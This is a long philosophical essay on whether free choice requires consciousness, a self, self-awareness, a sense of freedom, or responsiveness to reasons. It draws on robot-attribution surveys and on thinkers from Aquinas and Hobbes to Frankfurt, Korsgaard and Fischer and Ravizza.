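In the second study, Nahmias and colleagues told participants whether the robots were conscious. They recruited 474 students but excluded about 200, some because they failed attention checks or left questions blank, and others because the researchers dropped their condition. Students who read that the robots felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions gave the robots somewhat higher free-will ratings than students who read that they only appeared to. The result was borderline (p = .05). If the description had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in twenty.

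The students did not hold the conscious robots significantly more responsible. This is a problem for Nahmias and colleagues because the theories of blame and caring that inspired their proposal are largely about responsibility. They acknowledge that their results on responsibility were inconsistent and call for more research.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs about emotion explained the effect on free will. Describing the robots as conscious made students more willing to say that the robots could feel basic emotions such as fear, more complex ones such as guilt, and sensations such as the softness of a blanket. Ratings of both kinds of emotion predicted ratings of free will, but ratings of sensation did not. When the researchers took all three into account, the estimated effect of the description fell from 0.31 to almost zero, so emotion fully mediated the effect in the statistical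 sense.

This fits their proposal that free agents have to care, but does not establish it. The researchers varied consciousness as a whole, not emotion separately, so they cannot tell whether people consider robots free because they think robots have emotions. Both opinions could come from a general impression that the robots are like people. A better test would compare robots that have only emotions with robots that have only sensations.

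The dropped condition described robots whose experiences had no effect on what they did. Students responded to these robots much as they did to the ordinary conscious ones. Nahmias and colleagues think the students probably didn't understand the idea. If they did, their responses might suggest that people value experience even when it doesn't affect behavior.

The effect on free-will ratings was far smaller than Shepherd's, perhaps partly because the descriptions differed. Nahmias and colleagues said that the non-conscious robots processed information so that they could do everything humans do in just the same ways, and did not tell anyone that the robots failed to deliberate. Students rated the two kinds of robot about equally good at reasoning. If Shepherd's participants were partly reacting to a lack of deliberation, removing that difference should shrink the effect. This explanation remains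 uncertain because the participants also differed, since Shepherd recruited online workers and Nahmias and colleagues recruited students.

Research on existing AI systems has mostly examined consciousness and agency, not what free will requires. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that, in one study, most American participants attributed at least some felt experience to large language models, and that those more familiar with AI did so more. By contrast, *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people generally see these models as having moderate agency but very little experience. List cites a 2024 study by Astobiza that suggests a broadly negative public view of free will in AI. If people see language models as agents without much experience, the models would offer a more realistic version of the zombie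 test. Researchers would have to ask the same people to judge the models' experience, deliberation and free will.

### What such intuitions can prove

Shepherd argues that philosophers often support their theories by appealing to what most people find intuitive, and that "free will" is a concept people use to understand themselves and one another. A philosopher who thinks zombies could be free should therefore explain why so many people disagree. Shepherd does not claim that surveys can settle what free will is.

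One explanation is that people have never had to separate feeling from the other capacities of a free agent, because everyone they have held responsible was, as far as they knew, conscious. They may therefore treat consciousness as a sign of deliberation, understanding or concern for others, and deny free will to an unfeeling machine because they doubt that it has these. The small effect that Nahmias and colleagues found when they left reasoning intact partly supports this explanation. The explanation is incomplete, though, because their students still connected free will with emotion.

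Judgments about consciousness can be unreliable. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from why people think it is. It describes an earlier survey in which people's impressions of consciousness in AI dialogue depended less on how much the system seemed to know than on whether it expressed emotion and reflected on its own thinking. Some participants took a given cue as evidence of consciousness, while others took the same cue as evidence against it. People who judge that a robot is free because it seems to have feelings may be responding to cues of this kind, all of which a zombie would also produce.

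Philosophers who ignore surveys still rely on intuitions. As Madva points out, even Levy's theory depends on disputed intuitions about zombies. Levy assumes that feeling makes no difference to what a zombie can do, and infers that responsibility does not require feeling. A follower of Strawson assumes that responsibility does require it, and so concludes that a zombie must be unable to do something important. Neither can refute the other just by describing the zombie again. To make progress, a defender of the feeling requirement would have to identify a part of choosing, such as understanding a reason or having a value, that would be missing from the twin's decision to stay with its father.

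## Whether free choice needs a self and awareness of that self

Someone who doubts that the zombie twin chose freely may feel that nobody was there to do the choosing. That complaint can express any of three claims:

- Ownership: a choice is free only if someone makes it, as opposed to its merely happening in her.
- Self-awareness: a choice is free only if the person who makes it is aware of herself, or of her thoughts and actions as her own.
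- Felt freedom: a choice is free only if the person who makes it experiences herself as free.

A dog that runs to the yard for its bone seems to do so itself, and it has some awareness of its own body, but it presumably has no sense of being free. An argument that free choice requires one of these three things may therefore not show that it requires the others.

### How the agent drops out of the story

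Wittgenstein asked what is left of raising one's arm if we subtract the arm's going up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sleeper's arm may go up because someone is tickling her, but then she has not raised it. The standard answer is that a movement is an action if it has the right mental causes. For example, a woman's desire to greet a friend and her belief that waving will do it make her arm rise. Most philosophers of action now add an intention to these causes, because desires and beliefs alone do not seem to explain long-term planning or the guidance of movement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

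In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), David Velleman objects that this account leaves out the woman herself. Desires cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and she seems to be only the place where these events happen. *Agency and Alienation* quotes him describing the difficulty as one of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that weeks earlier his grievances had hardened into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution made his replies harsher. His desires caused a decision, and the decision caused the behaviour that carried it out. He may still think that the decision formed in him without his making it. Unlike the fall in Davidson's example, where a climber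 lets go of the rope by accident, the quarrel carried out the resolution exactly. So even when desires lead to behaviour without any such accident, the behaviour may not be the person's own choice.

One response is to add the agent as a further cause. Thomas Reid held that a choice is free only if the person, not his motives, produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual objection, which goes back to Hobbes, that this view places people outside the natural order of causes.

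*Agency and Alienation* rejects the standard account altogether and recommends starting with the agent's place in the world rather than the workings of her mind. It is people, not their desires, who wave and quarrel. But a man who deliberately ends a friendship and a man who discovers that he has ended one are both people in the world, so we still need to explain how they differ.

### Desires about desires

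In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) looks for the difference in the structure of a person's desires. He distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or be rid of certain desires. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave their drug so that he understands them better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. Frankfurt is more interested in second-order volitions, his term for cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act.

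Frankfurt imagines three people with the same irresistible addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, but always loses. He wants to abstain, and he wants that desire to win. Frankfurt thinks this addict can truthfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The third addict is a "wanton", Frankfurt's word for a being with no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires and plan cleverly how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which desire prevails.

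Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will and may be morally responsible for it, but that his will is not free, because the craving would win even if he stopped approving of it. These claims are compatible because they match the two common readings of a choice being "up to" someone. The willing addict is, in Frankfurt's view, the source of his choice, although he could not have chosen otherwise.

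Locke dismissed the question whether a man can will what he wills, because he thought anyone who asked it must suppose an endless series of wills, each determined by another. The case of the unwilling addict gives the question a clear meaning, because the desire that moves him to act is one he does not want to be moved by.

On this account, owning a desire requires self-awareness, because a person makes a desire his own by taking a stand on it, and he can do that only if he can represent the desire as his. Frankfurt says that people can become critically aware of their own wills only through reason, although they need not reflect every time they act. Some people, for example, act from kindness when they want to be kind, without forethought or effort.

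### Why a higher desire should speak for the agent

If the unwilling addict's wish to resist is only left over from his father's nagging, and he would be glad to lose it, then this second-order desire seems no more his own than the craving. A third-order desire could reject it, but we could also ask whether that desire is his own. Gary Watson (1975) raises this objection in *Free Agency*, asking why someone could not be a wanton about his second-order desires. Because they are simply more desires, he argues, adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires.

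Frankfurt anticipated the regress and held that a decisive commitment to a desire "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, there is nothing left for a third-order desire to settle. Watson finds this either arbitrary or damaging to Frankfurt's theory. If decisiveness just means refusing to ask further questions, it does not explain why the desire is the man's own. If commitment does explain it, then the explanation lies in the commitment rather than in higher-order desires, and people can commit themselves to a course of action without thinking about their desires.

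Watson replaces the hierarchy with a distinction between wanting and valuing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though neither sees anything good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She acts freely to the extent that these values move her to act.

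Watson argues that a person's values represent her point of view because she can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others. If she rejected them all, she would have no point of view from which to judge. Velleman gives a related answer to his own problem. He thinks the desire to act for reasons plays the agent's part in the mind, because anyone who questioned that desire would be looking for a reason, and so would already be acting on it. Both answers end the regress at something a person cannot disown while deciding what to do. But they do not show that whatever she cannot disown is truly hers, since she might be equally unable to disown what others had drilled into her. Watson later conceded that his account, like Frankfurt's, has trouble with brainwashing and with the contented citizens of *Brave New World*.

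Huckleberry Finn is another difficulty for Watson, because Huck protects Jim even though he sincerely judges that he shouldn't. By Watson's standard, this is more like acting on the squash player's urge than acting freely, yet many readers think Huck is at his best here. A defender could say that Huck's real values differ from the ones he would state. That seems right, but it means that what a person would say in a cool moment is not a reliable guide to her values.

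Watson and Frankfurt also differ on how much self-awareness ownership requires. Watson thinks that people deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is worth pursuing. That is a question about the world, and someone might answer it without having any view of her own desires. But Woodward cites King and Carruthers's point that it seems wrong to count an attitude among a person's established values unless she would consciously endorse it. King and Carruthers doubt that attitudes are ever conscious, and infer that people probably have no "true self" of this kind.

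### From a conscious subject to a self-aware one

Woodward's selfhood argument tries to connect ownership with consciousness directly:

1. Strictly speaking, a subject is a conscious subject, and unconscious states belong to her only in a derivative way.
2. An agent is a subject who acts or is able to act.
3. An action is free only if the agent generates it.
4. So an action is free only if a conscious subject generates it.

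The strength of the conclusion depends on what "generates" means. Different readings lead to the constitution, causal-dependence and counterfactual-dependence views, from strictest to loosest.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise. People who believe in a soul may accept it, and so may people who identify the self with a stream of experience or a story made out of experiences. Someone who thinks that a person is a living human being has no reason to accept it. On that view, a person's unconscious memories and habits are as much a part of her as her present thoughts, although she does not control all of them equally. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a free agent must be conscious, not that it must be self-aware, because a creature could have experiences without representing itself as their subject.

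Woodward's self-awareness argument comes closer:

1. Only consciousness gives people privileged access to their own mental states, meaning a way of knowing them that nobody else has.
2. An action is free only if the agent does it for a reason, or would have acted on a different reason had she had one.
3. She acts for a reason only if she has privileged access to that reason, and she has this access simply because she is performing the action.
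4. So an action is free only if she is, or could be, conscious of her reason for it.

The strongest version of the consciousness requirement is that the experience of acting must include the reason for the action. A weaker version requires the intention behind the action to be conscious. The weakest requires only that the agent could consciously consider reasons for doing something else. A driver who signals out of habit meets the weakest version but not the strongest.

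The third premise is the questionable one. The dog has a reason to run to the yard, and an observer can work out what that reason is, but nothing in the dog's behaviour suggests that it thinks of the reason as its own. To exclude the dog, a defender needs to explain why acting for a reason should require knowing that one has it.

### Stepping back from an impulse

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that self-awareness puts a distance between people and their impulses, so they have to decide what to do and are free to decide it. An animal that sees a threat and wants to run simply runs, but a person can notice the impulse and ask whether she should act on it. The strength of the impulse doesn't settle that question. She needs a consideration that she can endorse, and in Korsgaard's view reasons come from this need.

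Korsgaard holds that what people can endorse depends on their practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. The woman who turned down the job abroad may have thought of herself as a daughter and as someone who does not desert people. Taking the job would have meant revising that picture or living with having betrayed it.

Korsgaard's argument explains why a being that can step back needs reasons. It does not show that other beings have none, because the bone in the yard is reason enough for the dog. Korsgaard can answer that the dog responds to what is in fact a reason, while a person can act because she judges it to be one. The difference is real and may well matter to responsibility. Whether free will requires the ability to judge reasons depends on how much control someone has over an impulse she cannot examine. Frankfurt's wanton might have quite a lot, since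 he can delay, plan and choose between means, but he cannot object to the end they serve.

The argument also doesn't require people to step back from their impulses each time they act. A father who gives his child the last of the food without thinking of his own hunger has not examined his impulse, but he acts freely if he could have examined it. Korsgaard also faces a version of Watson's question, because we can ask what makes the father's endorsement his own. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she replies that people make themselves into unified agents by acting on principles they endorse. If so, the self is partly a product of choosing, and people cannot need a finished self before they can choose.

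### Knowing what one is doing and why

Asma thinks that free action requires awareness, and that this awareness is part of the action itself. Her view comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who noticed that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. A woman chopping an onion may need her eyes to chop it well, but she does not have to watch her hands to find out what she is doing. If someone asks her why she is doing it, she can say at once that she is making soup.

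On this view, the reason for an action is often a larger action that it is part of. For example, someone chops an onion because she is making soup. Asma argues that a person determines her own action when she understands it in this way while doing it, and this understanding causes her to do it. The person does not need to have deliberated beforehand.

The account also supports Asma's distinction between picking and choosing. Either of two similar onions would serve the same larger action, but choosing between houses in different cities may mean choosing between different lives. Asma thinks freedom increases with understanding. People who see how their actions fit into a conception of a good life can direct their lives as well as their movements.

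Asma says this also solves the problem of the climber, because an unnerving thought makes him let go, and his practical knowledge of letting go does not cause the movement. Whether this works depends on what "cause" means. If it means an ordinary cause, a climber's knowledge that he was starting to loosen his grip could presumably unnerve him too, and make him drop the rope. Anscombe seems to have meant that the agent's understanding makes the movement the action it is, much as the rules of chess make moving a piece of wood a move in a game. That avoids the problem, but understanding is then not the kind of cause neuroscientists look for, and Asma still has to explain how it affects what the body does.

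Understanding of this kind may also be too much to require. A woman might leave her marriage knowing that she has to go, but be unable to say what larger project this belongs to. Asma would probably count her as less self-determined than someone with a clear plan. But the decision may be the freest she has made for years, and she may understand it only later.

### Skill, childhood and mistaken reasons

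Skilled performers often say that they lose themselves in what they are doing. A beginner at the piano has to think about how to curl his fingers and when to look at the next bar, but Woodward suggests that an expert may consciously intend only to play "Für Elise". If freedom required attending to oneself, pianists would become less free as they practised.

Much of what the pianist no longer notices is detail. In an experiment that Woodward describes, participants saw two discs of the same size, one of which looked larger because of the circles around it. When they showed how big each disc looked with finger and thumb, they held them wider apart for the one that looked larger. When they reached for a disc, their grip fitted its real size. Woodward thinks it is misleading to call such unconscious control "zombie action", as some theorists do, because the person picks up the disc as she consciously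 intends and is unaware only of the exact width of her grip. The pianist likewise knows that she is playing "Für Elise" and why. Asma's condition therefore allows for absorption, which a requirement of constant self-attention would rule out.

Self-awareness can also shape actions in advance, as in Woodward's example of a man who keeps reaching for his phone while driving. He trains himself to squeeze the steering wheel whenever the phone vibrates, and eventually does so even when his mind is elsewhere. In Frankfurt's terms, he wanted his desire to drive safely to determine what he did, and he built a habit that makes it do so. The squeeze seems to be his own although he no longer notices it.

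Small children are a harder case. Frankfurt classes all very young children, along with animals, as wantons, who lack free will "by default". Yet a three-year-old who fetches her boots can say she is going to jump in puddles, so she knows what she is doing and why. She meets much of Asma's condition but perhaps none of Korsgaard's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, from intentional action, and both from the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. The child acts intentionally but does not yet belong in the last group.

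The boundary is also unlikely to be sharp. In Walter Mischel's experiments at a nursery school, children could have a small treat at once or a better one if they waited. Some covered their eyes or sang to themselves to manage their temptation, which suggests that they wanted to act on one desire rather than another, though they may only have been looking for a way to get the better treat. If free will comes in degrees, the child in her boots may have some of it before she has enough self-awareness to deserve serious blame.

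Evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons also challenges Woodward's self-awareness argument. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap went on to explain their choice, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been their reasons for choosing the other one.

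Very little depended on these choices, and the participants did know that they were choosing the face they found more attractive, as the experimenters had asked. Velleman's quarrel is more serious. His remarks served a purpose, so he seems to have had a reason for making them, but he was not aware of it. The third premise implies that he did not act for a reason. It seems more accurate to say that he acted for a reason he did not know about, and that this left him with less control. He did not know that he was ending the friendship, so he could not ask whether it was worth ending.

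Carruthers's theory that people always learn about their own thoughts by interpretation makes the premise still less plausible. If the theory is right, nobody has privileged access to their own reasons, and the argument would imply that nobody ever acts for a reason. A weaker premise would avoid this problem. People have more control over a motive when they can identify it, by whatever means, because they can then compare it with what they value.

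### Acting under the idea of freedom

Some philosophers think a free agent must also take herself to be free. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argues that a rational being can act only under the idea of freedom. Someone deciding what to do has to treat her conclusion as the result of her own reasoning. If she thought an outside impulse was dictating it, she could not regard it as her judgment. Kant infers that such a being is free for practical purposes, so any laws that would bind a free being also bind her. He put the argument this way to avoid having to prove theoretically that she is free.

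In *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, Searle (2010) starts from the experience of choosing. When he decided which presidential candidate to vote for, he did not experience his reasons as forcing the decision. He calls this the experience of a "gap" and finds it at three stages: a person's reasons do not seem to compel her decision, the decision does not seem to compel her to start acting on it, and having started to learn French or swim the English Channel does not seem to compel her to continue. People do not experience such a gap when they digest food or see what is in front of them, and they may not when they are gripped by an obsession or addiction.

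Like Kant, Searle thinks that people must presuppose that they are free when they act. A diner choosing between pork and veal cannot avoid choosing by telling the waiter that he is a determinist and will wait to see what happens, because he would understand even a refusal to order as his own choice. By contrast, Searle says, someone convinced that colours are an illusion could live consistently with that belief. But he admits that the presupposition of freedom might still be false, even though nobody can escape it.

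The diner's joke may show less than Searle thinks. Waiting is absurd because the diner won't order anything until he decides, even if determinism is true. To deliberate, he has to believe that the kitchen has both dishes, that his order depends on his decision, and that he has not yet decided, all of which a compatibilist can accept. Deliberation would presuppose an undetermined future only if people could not consider two options while believing that the past had already settled which one they would choose.

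Searle also claims that only conscious agents could have free will, because only they have a sense of alternative possibilities in the gap. This doesn't follow unless having alternatives requires sensing them. He defines the problem as whether any actions that follow from *conscious* decisions lack sufficient causes, which makes his claim look more secure than it is by excluding free but unconscious agents from the start.

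Galen Strawson treats belief in one's own freedom as a necessary condition of being free, but never a sufficient one, because he thinks nobody can be free in the way ultimate responsibility demands. In *Freedom and Belief* (1986), he imagines "natural Epictetans", named after the Stoic Epictetus, who want only what they are able to do and never hesitate or fail. They are intelligent and self-aware, but because nothing ever obstructs them, they have not formed the idea that anything is up to them. Strawson uses them to suggest that even a self-aware, rational agent may not be free if it has no sense of being free.

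One can share his doubt about these beings but explain it differently. They never face a hard choice, so they never have to weigh one option against another. If one of them had to choose between two friends who needed help, it would presumably see at once that it could go to either. They may simply have lacked practice in choosing, and the sense of freedom would come with that practice.

### Whether feeling free makes any difference

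Beliefs about one's options affect what one can do. Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room without knowing that somebody has locked the door. In the reverse case, a woman would like to leave but wrongly believes that the door is locked. She could walk out, but she doesn't consider it an option, so her belief seems to make her less free. But she lacks only information about a door, which a zombie could also lack, and which she could acquire without forming any opinion about free will.

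People's sense of being in charge does not match their actual control very closely. Wegner's participants took some credit for cursor movements that they had not made, and Spinoza joked that a stone in flight would think itself free if it were conscious. Woodward lists two disorders that also show this mismatch. People with delusions of alien control believe that someone else's will is directing what they do, though they may be making just the movements they meant to make. In utilisation behaviour, patients cannot stop themselves from responding in habitual ways to whatever is around them. François Lhermitte, the neurologist who described the condition, found that a patient might put a second pair of glasses on over the first because someone had handed it to him. These patients seem to feel that their actions are their own despite lacking control over them, since they do not usually find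 their behaviour alien and may explain that they thought they were supposed to use the objects.

Depersonalisation is a milder and more common disturbance. People who have it may feel like robots, or as though they are watching themselves from outside, but they continue to work, keep appointments and look after their families. Suppose a woman with depersonalisation decides to see a doctor. She weighs the embarrassment against the chance of help, and she would cancel the appointment if she recovered. Her decision seems to be up to her, although it does not feel that way to her. Galen Strawson could reply that she still believes she is free, even if she does not feel free.

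People who deny free will should be a good test of whether free choice requires believing that one is free. Caruso and Levy hold that nobody is ever morally responsible, and it would be odd if they had less control than their opponents over everyday choices such as what to order for lunch. Strawson might answer, with Searle, that sceptics cannot help presupposing their freedom when they choose. But then everyone who deliberates has the required belief, so it is not an extra condition that some deliberators could fail to meet. Strawson would also still have to explain to Nahmias and colleagues what a sense of freedom adds.

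### Whether there is a self at all

David Hume challenged the ownership claim more directly. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and never a self that had them. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions in constant change. Buddhist philosophers had denied a lasting self many centuries earlier. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, the monk Nagasena asks the king whether his chariot is the axle, the wheels or the frame, or something apart from them all. The king answers no each time, and agrees that "chariot" is only a convenient name for the parts when suitably arranged. Nagasena says the same about his own name.

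If a free choice needs an owner and there is no self to own it, nobody chooses freely. Hume, a compatibilist, did not draw this conclusion. He thought people have liberty if they can act, or refrain from acting, as they will. Early Buddhist texts also still treat intention as morally important, and even identify karma with it. Modern interpreters disagree about whether this leaves room for moral responsibility. Charles Goodman argues that Buddhists should give up both moral responsibility and resentment, because there is nobody to deserve blame. Mark Siderits thinks they can keep responsibility at the level of ordinary talk about persons, just as they can still say that the king arrived by chariot.

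The chariot analogy suggests that ownership does not require a separate inner thing. A chariot can carry someone because its parts work together, and a person might make a choice because her memories, values and reasoning work together. No-self arguments do little damage to the accounts of Frankfurt and Watson, who explain ownership by relations among a person's attitudes. They do much more damage to premise 1 of Woodward's selfhood argument if that premise means that a single lasting subject underlies the stream of consciousness.

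Although Velleman began by asking where the agent was, he does not believe the self is a special part of the mind. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) argues that the word "self" marks a way of thinking about something as oneself, rather than picking out a single entity. This way of thinking need not involve the word "I". A visual scene, for example, is seen from a particular point, so it implicitly refers to the viewer even though she does not appear in it.

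Velleman compares a person's self-image to a photograph in a mental album, which shows one person among others and has "This is me" written on the back. The self-image includes her name, looks, beliefs and personality. If it becomes incoherent, she may say that she no longer knows who she is, although she has not become a different person.

Having this picture of oneself can partly make it true. Thinking of himself as interested in jazz can help make someone interested, because it leads him to go to concerts and listen differently. The effect has limits, since thinking of himself as tall won't make him taller. But many traits that matter for choice, such as loyalty or an ambition to cure cancer, depend on what a person goes on to do. This gives some content to Korsgaard's idea that people constitute themselves, without requiring a hidden self to do the constructing.

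Thomas Metzinger goes further in *Being No One* (2003), arguing that nobody has ever had a self. On his account, the brain builds a model of the whole organism, which people take for a self because they cannot recognise it as a model while using it. A defender of free will can accept this if the model lets someone recognise a motive as hers, compare it with her other commitments and act accordingly. The choice would then belong to the human being who uses the model, not to the model itself.

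A constructed self can still be the wrong kind for free choice. People raised in a cult may have a detailed and stable self-image that fits everything they do, because others designed it that way. They can reflect on an impulse and endorse or reject it, but only by standards the cult gave them. Everyone gets their first standards from other people, so the origin of these standards alone cannot be what makes people raised in a cult less free. The more important difference may be whether people can notice when their standards conflict with other things they know, and change those standards.

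## Reasoning and imagined options as what sets human choice apart

People raised in a cult may be conscious and have a clear sense of who they are. If they are less free than other people, they must lack something else. Most proposals about what that could be involve reasoning, or imagining what one might do. A good candidate should pass four tests:

- Ordinary adults have it.
- People lack it, or have much less of it, in clear cases of unfreedom such as sleepwalking or an irresistible craving.
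- It explains why a choice is up to the person who makes it. All free people have kidneys, but their kidneys don't make them free.
- We can describe it without using the word "free" or an equivalent. Someone who says that people are free because they have the power to choose freely has explained nothing.

Many philosophers also expect animals to lack whatever capacity makes human choices free, but that capacity might make some animals' choices free as well. So it is worth asking whether animals have each proposed capacity, though if they do, that alone is not a reason to reject the proposal.

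### Aquinas's sheep

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave an influential account of how human choice differs from animal behavior. In *Whether man has free-will?*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he contrasts a stone, a sheep and a person. The stone falls without judging anything. The sheep sees a wolf and judges by instinct that it should run. A person compares reasons, and reasoning about what to do can lead to opposite conclusions, much as a skilled speaker can argue either side of a debate. Aquinas infers that nature does not limit a person's judgment to a single course, and that people are therefore free.

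In *De veritate*, Aquinas says that animals have "a sort of conditional freedom", because they act if they judge that they should and don't act otherwise. But he thinks that nature determines their judgment, so an angry dog, for example, has to bark and give chase.

Ordinary adults compare reasons, and we can describe how they do it without mentioning freedom. Addiction is more of a problem for this account. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may compare his reasons carefully, conclude that he should abstain, and take the drug anyway. Aquinas acknowledges that desire can resist reason, though it normally obeys. So for a choice to be free, the person must compare reasons, and the conclusion must affect what they do.

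It is also unclear how far the ability to compare options explains why a choice is up to someone. Even when there are good arguments on both sides of a question, the ones that occur to a particular woman, together with her character and mood, may leave her only one conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars read Aquinas as a compatibilist because much of what he says is consistent with choices being determined in this way. Others point to a passage in which he says the will can refuse to consider an attractive option, or consider its bad side instead. That would give people some control over their attention as well as an ability to compare. A man who wants another drink can make himself think about the next morning, and this seems to give him more say over what he does.

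Aquinas's picture of animals is too simple. A ewe with a young lamb will sometimes stand and face a dog that she would otherwise run from, so her response depends on more than the sight of a predator. He also argues that advice, commands, rewards and punishments would be pointless without free will, but shepherds reward and punish their dogs to good effect. Advice is a better sign of a difference between people and animals, because it works only on someone who can understand a reason.

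### Whether a horse deliberates

John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry, defended a version of Aquinas's view against Thomas Hobbes after the two argued in front of the Marquis of Newcastle. Bramhall wrote his case in 1645 and it was published in 1655, according to the editor of his *The works of the Most Reverend Father in God*.

Paul Russell, in *The Free Will Problem*, explains that Bramhall separated free acts from merely voluntary ones. An act is voluntary if it comes from the agent's own desire and she has at least some idea of its purpose. It is free only if she also chose it after deliberating. Bramhall thought animals, young children and mad people act voluntarily but not freely, as do sensible adults when they act without thinking.

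Hobbes answered that animals deliberate too. A horse shies away from a strange shape in the road, then comes forward again to avoid the spur. Hobbes argued that a man who deliberates does the same, moving towards an action when he hopes for something from it and away from it when he is afraid. Deliberation, for Hobbes, is just this alternation of desires and fears, and the will is the last of them before the action. Mad people also deliberate, but they choose badly because their illness distorts how things appear to them. Hobbes granted that people, unlike animals, can use language to reason in general terms, but he denied that this made human deliberation a different kind of process.

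Bramhall replied that the horse is only afraid. To deliberate, it would have to compare the danger of going on with the danger of staying where it is, and perhaps consider whether letting down the master who feeds it would be ungrateful. Bramhall thought that children become free gradually as they learn to reason, and that people who are mad only at times can deliberate between episodes.

Hobbes was right that the horse's behaviour depends on more than one consideration, but being pushed back and forth by two fears is different from keeping both in mind and asking which matters more. His account also counts some clearly unfree actions as free. An addict's craving may alternate with his fear of arrest until he acts on the craving, and Hobbes would have to say that the addict deliberated and then did what he willed. Hobbes accepted, as Russell notes, that liberty in his sense does not distinguish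 people from animals, or moral agents from anyone else, so he had to distinguish them in some other way.

Bramhall, by contrast, excludes too much. He discusses a man who deliberately learns French and later, in a rage, insults a friend in it. Bramhall says learning French was free but the insult was not, because the man did not stop to think. Most people would still blame him for the insult. As with Asma's cyclist, the deciding factor seems to be that he could have stopped to think.

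Bramhall also tried to explain why deliberation makes a choice up to the agent. He said that the will has power over itself, because it orders the understanding to consider the options and then accepts or rejects its advice. Hobbes found this absurd and said that the man, not his will, does the willing. Even if Bramhall's idea makes sense, a will with "power over itself" sounds very much like a free will, so his explanation seems circular.

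### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza, whose standard of control Levy borrowed, avoid this circle in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask how the process that led to a person's action would have worked if she had had different reasons, not whether she deliberated. They argue that even if determinism is true, people can have the control that moral responsibility requires.

They focus on the process because of a kind of example that Frankfurt made famous. Suppose a man decides for himself how to vote. He doesn't know that a scientist has put a device in his brain that would have forced him to vote the same way if he had started to lean towards another candidate. He could not have voted differently, but he seems responsible, because the device did nothing. His own deliberation responded to reasons, even though the device would have overridden it.

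Fischer and Ravizza's account has three parts:

- *Receptivity* is the capacity to recognise reasons. The pattern has to make sense. If someone would see a price of £1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket, but not a price of £2,000, he does not understand what makes the price a reason. He must also be able to recognise some moral reasons.
- *Reactivity* is the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. Fischer and Ravizza require much less of this. It is enough if the same process would have led the person to act differently in response to at least one good reason to do so.
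- *Ownership* means that the process is the person's own. She makes it her own by coming to see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes. She must also base this view of herself on evidence, which is meant to exclude people whose motives or self-image someone else has implanted.

Suppose a man addicted to heroin plans to use it tonight. He would go ahead even if his partner threatened to leave him, or if it meant losing his job or missing his daughter's birthday. But he would stop if a police officer came into the room, or if he learned that the heroin was poisoned. He recognises all five as good reasons not to use it, so his receptivity to reasons is intact, but he would act on only two of them.

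On Fischer and Ravizza's standard, someone who would stop for only one good reason may still control what he does. They argue that a process able to respond to one good reason to stop could respond to others, so his failure to act on the others does not show that he was unable to. This is hard to believe in extreme cases. Alfred Mele describes an agoraphobic man who would leave his house if it caught fire but cannot bring himself to go next door for his daughter's wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that the fire would trigger a different process, perhaps panic. Their account would then depend on how we tell one process from another, and they offer no general rule for that. It seems better to say that the ability to act on reasons comes in degrees, and that the agoraphobic man has very little of it when it comes to going outside.

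The heroin user probably has more reactivity to reasons. In the 1990s, the psychologist Stephen Higgins and colleagues found that people dependent on cocaine stayed off it for longer when they received vouchers for clean urine tests. If someone can resist a craving for the sake of a voucher, the craving is not irresistible. If addiction usually leaves people some reactivity, most addicts are less free than other people but not completely unfree. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would have no reactivity, because no reason could overcome his craving.

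Responsiveness to reasons is therefore a strong candidate for the capacity that makes choice free. Ordinary adults have it, compulsion reduces it, and Fischer and Ravizza can describe it without using the word "free". It also partly explains why a choice is up to someone, because what she does depends on what she sees reason to do.

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition is less convincing. Sceptics such as Caruso and Levy presumably do not see themselves as fair targets of blame, so the condition implies that their decisions do not come from processes of their own, which seems false.

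Animals are a further difficulty. A bird feeding on berries may leave when a hawk appears, or when it sees a better bush. It responds to real reasons to leave, even if it cannot step back and judge them as reasons, as Korsgaard would require. Fischer and Ravizza can still deny that it is responsible, because it does not recognise moral reasons or regard itself as a target of blame. But the bird's ignorance of morality seems irrelevant to whether its choice between two bushes is up to it.

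### How many options a person can construct

Chandra Sripada thinks that accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's explain how an agent selects from her options but not how she comes up with them. Many animals are good at selecting. A rat at a fork in a maze remembers which arm had food and goes that way. People are much better than other animals at constructing options, and Sripada argues that this makes them distinctively free.

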